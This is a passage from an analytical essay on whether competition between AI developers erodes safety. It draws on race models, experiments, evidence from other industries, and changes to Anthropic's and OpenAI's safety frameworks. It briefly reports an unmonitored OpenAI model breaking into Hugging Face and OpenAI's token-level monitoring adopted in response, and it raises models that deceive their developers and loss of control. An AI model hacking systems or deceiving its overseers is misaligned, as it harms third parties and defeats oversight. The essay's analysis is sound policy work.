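The labs respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels some of its benefit. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise their research share to 61 per cent, which brings the chance back up to 66 per cent. These results show that audits would have to increase safety effort a great deal to make up for not limiting speed. They don't show whether the accord's audits will work, since the model contains no auditors.

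### Where the calibration fails

Gan's numbers don't fit the fastest takeoffs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no level of competition leads labs to choose the assumed 50 per cent research share. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab reduces its exposure more by hurrying. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better by slowing down almost completely or by racing as fast as it could.

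This is a serious limitation for an argument about takeoffs lasting months or less, though the main comparison still holds. If the contest keeps its original strength and a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, racing labs speed up further and finish in seven, with a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 63 months and the chance falls to 10 per cent.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Discounting and the shared hazard alone would then push labs beyond the assumed speed, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5 to 10 per cent. Estimates for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general ones, but many researchers may still hold views that the main calibration can't represent. It also fails if more than about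 79 per cent of the hazard comes from having models in use, or if a year's pause at the start would leave more than a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### How many racers it takes

The two models differ on how much danger a single racing developer creates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm creates danger, so one firm that races past the safety threshold exposes everyone to the full hazard. Gan's model adds up the hazard from every lab, so if only one of three labs races, it contributes a third of the hazard that all three would.

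The difference is large even with the same inputs. The table compares Gan's way of adding up the hazard with a rule that counts only the leading lab. Both use his figures for labs that race or follow the common rule, with the labs' speeds held fixed.

| Labs that race, out of three | Chance of catastrophe if every lab adds hazard | Chance if only the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
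| One | 39% | 75% |
| Two | 61% | 75% |
| Three | 75% | 75% |

If only the leader matters, one racing developer is as bad as three, and the other two achieve nothing by holding back once it is in front. If every lab adds hazard, one racer still raises the chance from 6 to 39 per cent, but each lab that holds back lowers the risk. Gan's main case divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so one racer among ten would contribute only a tenth of it. This may understate the effect of a single racer in a larger industry, because a dangerous system doesn't become safer when there are more companies.

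Counting only the leader also means that a careful leader can remove the whole hazard by slowing down, whereas one of Gan's labs can remove only its own third. This helps explain why great danger leads to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months amounts to an average hazard of about 92 per cent a year. If safety advanced at half of full speed and that hazard were constant, Fudenberg and Koh's racing strategy would remain an equilibrium only if a year of racing multiplied a firm's profits more than sixfold. The comparison is rough, since most of the danger in Gan's takeoff comes near the end. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond as the race goes on, while Gan's labs must commit at the beginning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses part of what is missing by examining how rivals could detect and answer a secret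 advance. It finds that growing computing power during a pause leaves them less time to do so.

Neither model really contains a developer with weak controls. Fudenberg and Koh's firms share one safety threshold, and Gan's labs have the same safety knowledge at any given time, so a developer can be reckless only by going too fast. A company that reaches a level of capability two years after the leader did, with much worse safeguards than the leader had, adds no hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model and no more than a careful lab would in Gan's. Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's version of the argument is about such a company, so these results neither support nor refute it.

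## Evidence from experiments and other fields that competition lowers safety

The race models calculate what developers would do if they responded predictably to their incentives. Real people might be more careful or more reckless. Nobody can run the AI race both with and without rivals, so the best available evidence comes from games played for small sums and from other fields where researchers have measured both competition and quality.

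### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers recruited 471 people online to race in pairs, and 340 of them finished. Each player represented a company and chose in every round between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

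Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each. Players also earned points as they went: one each if both played Safe, two each if both played Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves the player had made, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

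A nine-round race in the 90 per cent version shows how strong the temptation to play Unsafe was. Two players who always play Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both always play Unsafe, they tie and can expect about 7 points each. The table compares these payoffs with what players did from the second round on.

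| Maximum chance of a setback | Points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Players in the 90 per cent version chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though they would have done far better if both had stayed safe. People clicking at random would have chosen Unsafe half the time too, so this is weaker evidence of a trap than it may seem. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and they were not. Players in the 10 per cent version chose Unsafe more often, but the lower risk may not be the only reason. The researchers added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two.

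The players' attitudes to risk explained almost none of the variation in whether they played Unsafe. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe. A statistical model that includes only these choices, personal details and the version of the game scores 0.006 on a measure of fit where 0.2 would be excellent. Adding the players' previous moves and positions raises the score to 0.039. What happened during the race therefore mattered more than attitudes to risk, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

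The rival's last move had the clearest effect. Suppose a player who is roughly level and has just played Safe would have an even chance of playing Unsafe next if the rival had also played Safe. If the rival had played Unsafe instead, the chance would rise to about 65 per cent. The "pace-setter" version of the argument depends on this kind of response, in which one reckless competitor makes another less careful. But in the researchers' preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the chance rises only to about 57 per cent and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. That analysis may miss some copying, because it treats two players who have drawn each other into constant Unsafe play as a generally unsafe pair.

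The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players have just played Safe, being a full step behind raises an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. A player is that far behind only when the rival has made two more Unsafe moves. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the model leaves out each player's first move. Among players who have just played Unsafe, those who are behind are slightly less likely to do it again. Players who like taking risks tend to be ahead as a result, which could hide a real effect of being behind. Still, these results only weakly support the idea that the most dangerous racer is a desperate one who has fallen behind. The researchers also began looking for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

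The experiment had no version without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less safe. It shows at most how people behave once they are competing. Executives may feel the same urge as the volunteers to match a rival's move, but they have months to decide and must answer to lawyers, employees and regulators. The volunteers had two minutes for each move and could earn a bonus of at most £5, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. Higher stakes could make people more careful or more desperate, and the experiment didn't test which.

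Role-play exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as AI companies and governments, allow a much wider range of moves. They can reveal a misunderstanding or a bargain that a simple model leaves out. They are poor evidence of how often races turn dangerous, because the organisers decide how quickly AI advances and how much a precaution disadvantages the player who takes it. A high rate of disaster might therefore be due as much to the rules as to the players' choices. Repeating the same game with and without rivals would be a fairer test of whether competition lowers safety.

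### Racing to publish a protein structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team usually grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the shape that fits the results. More time tends to produce a better model, but it also gives another team a chance to publish first. Teams work largely in secret, so they often don't know whether they have a rival. This resembles the situation in the race models, which are easier to test in biology than in AI because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records dates and checks the quality of every structure in a standard way.

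Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They counted a race when a second team submitted the same protein before the archive released the first team's structure. This measure misses rivals who gave up early and imagined rivals who still made a team hurry. Hill and Stein therefore also predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using characteristics such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins with more predicted citations would be expected to attract more competitors, and about 10 per cent of structures near the top of this ranking were in a recorded race, compared with 6 per cent near the bottom.

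University and company teams finished important structures about two and a half months sooner than less important ones, when the typical time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the result was 1.8 years. The important structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one worse than three-quarters of the others. The same senior scientists did lower-quality work on important proteins than on obscure ones, so the gap can't be entirely due to careless scientists choosing important proteins.

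To test whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein compared competing teams with publicly funded groups whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures and have much less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as importance rose, but by much less. The difference between the two kinds of team suggests that competition lowered the quality of important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

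The comparison could show a similar pattern without any rushing, because a university team might publish a rough structure of an important protein but not bother to publish an equally rough one of an obscure protein. A direct comparison also gives weaker support, since structures in a recorded race were about as good as others of similar size from the same year. Hill and Stein think their record of races is too crude to reveal the effect.

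A survey experiment avoids both problems by changing nothing except the threat of competition. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that the chance of a rival was less than 10 per cent and others that it was more than 90 per cent. The group facing the higher chance expected to take 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the other group, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower. Apparently most would save time by working harder or putting other projects aside. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. However, only about a tenth of the structural biologists contacted replied, and scientists may be less careful in a real project than they say they would be in an imaginary one.

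This is among the closest real-world tests of the mechanism, because it combines a reward for being first, hidden progress, an objective measure of quality and a comparison group that was hardly racing. The pressure to be first had an effect even though losing was far from ruinous. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. If AI companies believe that the winner takes nearly everything, they have a much stronger reason to hurry.

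AI developers may also have a stronger reason to be careful than scientists who publish protein structures, because a poor structure doesn't kill the scientist who publishes it and other teams can correct it. Later structures closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality, although the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear and the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. After a large enough AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

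### Garages, carmakers and power stations

A lapse in safety can also be what a customer wants. In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive pollution, and a driver whose car fails may have to pay for repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, this meant that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

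Several comparisons suggest that garages with more competitors passed more cars because they cheated to keep customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Other garages did not become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point for cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the rules made a pass easier to fake, and had practically no effect on newer cars. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few loyal customers, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

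Carmakers cheated more on emissions where they faced fiercer competition, according to a working paper by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra that Kellogg Insight describes in *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017). The paper used roadside measurements of nitrogen oxides from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. Buyers could notice a car's price and power but had almost no way to check its nitrogen oxide emissions, so a company could let its cars pollute more in order to compete on what buyers noticed.

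Stricter limits had a larger effect than competition in Hu and Chopra's models, with each 1 per cent tightening raising the probability of misconduct by 1.72 per cent. They concluded that tightening a rule without improving its enforcement can backfire. But more violations don't necessarily mean more pollution. If a limit falls from 100 units to 50 and a car's emissions fall from 100 to 70, the car now breaks the limit even though it pollutes less. Similarly, a stricter AI safety rule could make companies safer on average even if more of them broke it.

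The evidence from medicines is less clear. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes a study of 939 drug recalls at 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. More competition from generic drugs was associated with more recalls for manufacturing problems, which suggests lower quality. But companies facing more competition may also have reported fewer of the recalls left to managers' judgement. Recall counts depend on companies' willingness to admit faults as well as on drug quality, so an honest company can look worse than a secretive one.

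The best evidence against the claim that competition lowers safety comes from nuclear power. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, which might be expected to cause more accidents.

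Hausman thinks the reason is that an idle reactor loses its owner a great deal of money. Once built, a reactor produces power much more cheaply than fossil fuel plants, so a competitive owner earns large profits whenever it runs. A regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers and had less to gain from avoiding a shutdown. The incentive to avoid shutdowns favors safety only if a regulator is strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Otherwise, an owner could skip the repairs and keep the reactor running.

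The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found much smaller and less significant effects on emergency shutdowns. Hausman answered their criticisms in a short reply, *Comment* (2019). The safest reading is that competition didn't make these reactors noticeably more dangerous. Their operators were also competing to sell electricity, not racing to build something first, so stopping for a month of repairs lost them only that month's income.

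Hausman's measures also can't show whether the risk of a meltdown changed. Suppose a reactor has one every 10,000 years on average. Fifty reactors running for ten years would then have about a 5 per cent chance of a meltdown. If competition doubled the danger, the chance would be about 10 per cent, and there would most likely still be no meltdown. Small incidents are useful warnings only if whatever prevents them also prevents disasters. An AI company could likewise become very good at preventing everyday failures without reducing its chance of a catastrophe.

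### When competition lowers safety

Competition lowers safety most when a lapse helps the competitor and hurts somebody else. A garage that passed a polluting car kept a customer, and the people breathing the fumes didn't know which garage was responsible. A reactor's owner, by contrast, lost money as soon as a fault forced a shutdown. The cases differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from them exactly how much this condition matters, but this condition explains the contrast better than the strength of competition alone.

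The evidence about detection is stronger because it comes from within one industry. The same garages, facing the same nearby rivals, became more lenient with older cars but not with cars whose tests were harder to fake. Making a lapse visible is not always enough, though. Specialists could judge a protein structure once it was public, but by then whoever published first had received the credit. A check has to come early enough to affect the reward, as when a regulator can keep a reactor closed.

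Companies also have less reason to be careful when they are likely to close soon. New garages had less to lose from being caught because they were likely to fail anyway. Hausman similarly warns that the owner of a reactor about to close might skip repairs. An AI company running out of money could therefore be more dangerous than a profitable one with the same rivals, whether or not it is behind in capability.

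Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make a company bear costs that would otherwise fall on others, but only up to what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it. Hausman argues that the owners of nuclear reactors likewise have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because their liability for one is limited.

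Under these conditions, competition can make an AI company safer in some ways and less safe in others. If its coding assistant deletes customers' files, the customers will notice at once and may switch to a rival, so competition should make the assistant more reliable. Few customers can tell whether the company's model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, or whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that arises once in a million uses. These risks are more like nitrogen oxide emissions, and a company under competitive pressure could neglect the controls against them while its product became steadily better and, for everyday purposes, safer.

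## What developers' own rules and conduct show

AI companies have written rules for many of the controls that customers can't check. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. If competition lowers safety, such rules should get weaker as the race gets tighter, and the first promises to be dropped should be those that take the most time to keep.

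### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of capability and set out safeguards for each, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, mainly defends against people with fairly modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

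The promise had a narrow exception from the start. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, even if that developer wasn't malicious and no catastrophe was imminent. In return, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund found the wider exception in a footnote. It isn't among the eleven changes Anthropic lists in its log for that version.

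Anthropic explained several other changes without mentioning rivals. In 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments of a model it was still improving, from three months' worth of improvements to six, because its teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first used ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get round a model's filters than to steal its weights. The argument is reasonable, though the timing might suggest that Anthropic was fitting the standard to what it could achieve.

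Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It defended the change by arguing that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful companies would fall too far behind to do useful safety work. It admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still contains the same passage.

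By its own account, Anthropic was responding to a careless rival it expected to face, not one that had already overtaken it. The "pace-setter" version of the argument allows for this.

The new policy also changed the default from waiting to continuing when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Suppose a future model requires security that would take the company six months to build. Under the old rules, it had to wait unless it could point to a rival that was going ahead without equivalent protection. Under the new ones, it can go ahead unless it is clearly in the lead or has strong evidence that its rivals are well protected.

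Anthropic's promises became weaker in areas including automated AI research, the starting point of most fast-takeoff arguments. The company had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Even at the higher threshold, Anthropic now recommends a strong argument for safety to the whole industry but doesn't promise to make one itself. It promises instead to work towards a list of goals, such as keeping and analysing records of all critical development work, and to publish reports on its progress.

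### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The promises about delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the higher threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
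| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
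| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, without strong safeguards | No specific promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The appendix contains only the first three situations. The whole argument about weak controls concerns the fourth, which may also be the most common. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race that close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

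The promise to match careful competitors is fragile for a different reason. It applies only if all competitors are careful. If Anthropic had five competitors and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 59 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. One careless developer, or one secretive developer that might be careless, is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

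These promises could soon matter, because Anthropic considers it has met the threshold for automated research. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies are creating risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These requirements make that justification harder to use quietly, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

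Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation and might have brought in regulators. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice that signalled the danger was real. A report in which the company admits high risk and then defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also feared that companies that had copied Anthropic's rules would weaken theirs too, without adopting the new reports that version 3.0 introduced, and they argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

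Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause more favorably when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it expected to fall behind if it did. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without conditions, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

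Their defence is persuasive about honesty but less reassuring about risk. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the new policy only revealed an existing weakness in its controls. The other companies with similar frameworks may have the same weakness, in which case they would behave less carefully under pressure than they have promised in writing.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI adopted one of its own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must meet four conditions:

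1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to show that they are.

OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". If a rival cut its testing from eight weeks to four, OpenAI could cut its own to five but not to three, so two companies that both followed this condition could not keep undercutting each other. But several careful companies could still all drop to just above the level of one careless rival. Fortune (2025) reported the day after publication that the clause had attracted criticism.

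Whether OpenAI could honestly claim to meet the condition about overall risk depends on how the harm would come about. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival has already released such a model, weaker filters at OpenAI may add little danger. Loss of control is different, because each company's system can act against its developer's wishes independently. Suppose the rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and weaker safeguards raise the chance for OpenAI's from 1 to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from 10.9 to 14.5 per cent. The clause is therefore much easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control, but OpenAI doesn't distinguish between them.

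Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause, because the company's Safety Advisory Group takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the four conditions to this decision, so a careless rival could in principle lead OpenAI to lower its standard without announcing it publicly.

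OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version to a new model on 1 September, so the adjustment clause remained in force at least until then. By contrast, another rule in the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first model to test that rule.

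### Shorter reviews and an unmonitored model

When OpenAI's 2025 framework came out, The Decoder noted that the company had reportedly made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4 in 2023. We would expect this in a race to the bottom, though shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. OpenAI said in the framework that it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

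The time a company spends testing each model is also a poor measure of how much testing it does overall. Suppose a company used to spend 24 weeks testing one model a year and now spends four weeks testing each of six models a year. It still does 24 weeks of testing a year, but it can no longer complete a test lasting more than four weeks before releasing a model.

Some important tests do take longer. In explaining the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described how hard it is to find out whether its models would really help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most of the quick tests, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. So Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Rapid progress can therefore weaken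 the evidence about safety even if no company cuts its testing.

The clearest failure of controls at OpenAI had a different cause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company with no rivals could make the same mistake. Competition may still have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry might have routinely monitored every model, but Pachocki did not mention it in his explanation.

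OpenAI then accepted some delay when early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused some internal work on the model, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. It also paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed its new precautions to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra.

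The new monitoring checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing that a task needs, so ten days' work would take 12 on the same chips. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires it for one of the main stages of training in its most capable models. OpenAI adopted the monitoring in the middle of a race, which counts against the view that competitors always drop controls that slow them down. But the company did so only after an accident, and a control introduced that late would be of little use if the first accident were a catastrophe.

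The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The report is weak evidence until that disagreement is resolved.

Outsiders often can't settle such questions because the most informative documents are partly secret. Anthropic previously had to show its full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since July 2026 the required minimum has been 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. Competition can add to this secrecy even when a developer has good motives, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

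### Evidence that standards also rise

Companies have copied one another's precautions as well as their exceptions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, but a competitor's account supports it. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and credits Meta with influencing which dangers it chose to track.

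Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process a "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also accepts that commercial competition creates a "very real" race to the bottom. Both can happen at once, because rivals have a reason to copy a precaution that attracts good researchers but not one that delays every model by six months.

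Version 3.0 fits this pattern. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, having already found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. It attached conditions only to stronger protections that it had not yet built, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing its models. Claude's users therefore lost no protection on the day the policy changed, but Anthropic had promised less for the future models that worry people most.

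### The six-week delay

Nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

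Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped only one training run. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks looking for better algorithms and improving those models, so most of the progress continues.

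These two judgements are compatible. Releasing a product six weeks late may lose a company a good deal of business, even if the research that could lead to a takeoff barely slows down. The delay could also reduce risk without postponing anything dangerous, if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. The estimate of two to three days covers only how much later capabilities would arrive and leaves out the value of having better security by then.

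Anthropic made a second change at the same time. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if the company kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a larger effect than the longer delay in pretraining because it applies to every new model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

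Both estimates rely on the same model of a takeoff that nobody has observed, so they are not independent. They do suggest that Anthropic gives up little of its position in the race through its restraint, which is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a critic who wants AI development to stop, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison is unfair to a measure that Amodei himself called a small first step, but it is about right on the measure's size.

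A company acting alone also can't do much about the danger from other companies. In Gan's model, even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Amodei therefore presented the delay alongside proposed legislation that would bind every frontier company.

### Did competition weaken the rules?

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause has at least three possible explanations. Competition may have caused it or served as a convenient justification, or the promise may have been unworkable even without competitors.

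Anthropic explained the change differently in the policy and in the announcement published the same day. In the policy, it attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do. In the announcement, it gave a combination of three reasons: it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for later levels were very hard for one company to provide. Only the last two have much to do with competitors, and both could apply even if no competitor were reckless.

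The strongest evidence that the rules were unworkable concerns security. The research organisation RAND has described a standard that would stop even the most capable intelligence agencies from stealing a model, and it considers the standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could not meet it alone even if it had no rivals. The company could still have kept its promise to pause by stopping until somebody worked out how to meet the standard, but by its own account this was unattractive because others would carry on. Anthropic therefore gave up the pause because of the technical difficulty and the competition together, and a company with a secure monopoly would have had much less reason to do so.

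Even a company with no competitors would face uncertainty about thresholds. It would also have the incentive Williams and Freund describe not to admit that a model is dangerous, because it would have to accept expensive restrictions as soon as it did. These problems are a good explanation for why Anthropic stopped listing detailed safeguards for distant levels of capability, but a poor one for why it removed the promise to keep risk acceptable, since it could have kept that promise while changing how it measured the risk.

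The possibility that competition was only a justification is harder to rule out, because the argument against stopping suits a company with a model to sell. Anthropic weakened its own case by admitting that the situation it feared had not arisen, and it later delayed a training run when its rules did not require it to. Both facts count against pure pretence, but the admission was a few words in a long policy and the delay was short, so a company with mixed motives could easily have done both.

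The company probably retreated from the pause partly because it expected competition, and partly because the science of testing could not support the original rules. The way the exception grew supports the role of competition. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, in 2024 it extended to any frontier rival without equivalent safeguards, and by 2026 it had become the normal basis for the company's strongest promises. But this trend comes from a single company, and over the same period its models became more capable and its future safeguards more expensive. Those changes could have produced the same trend without any rivals.

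A law that imposed the same strong safeguards on every frontier developer would help to distinguish between these explanations. If competition was the main obstacle, Anthropic should then accept delays that it now refuses to promise. The appendix to its policy commits it to do so when all its competitors are demonstrably careful. If Anthropic looked for a new exception instead, competition was probably not the main reason.

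## Whether a fast takeoff leaves one developer alone in front

Amodei could call six weeks a substantial delay because the leading AI companies are so close together. A few weeks would matter far more in a fast takeoff, because capability would be rising faster. But if rivals build an equally good system soon afterwards, the winner may gain little beyond some extra sales. Who arrives first matters to the rest of the world only if the lead lasts or the leader uses it to do something irreversible.

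### What a six-month lead is worth

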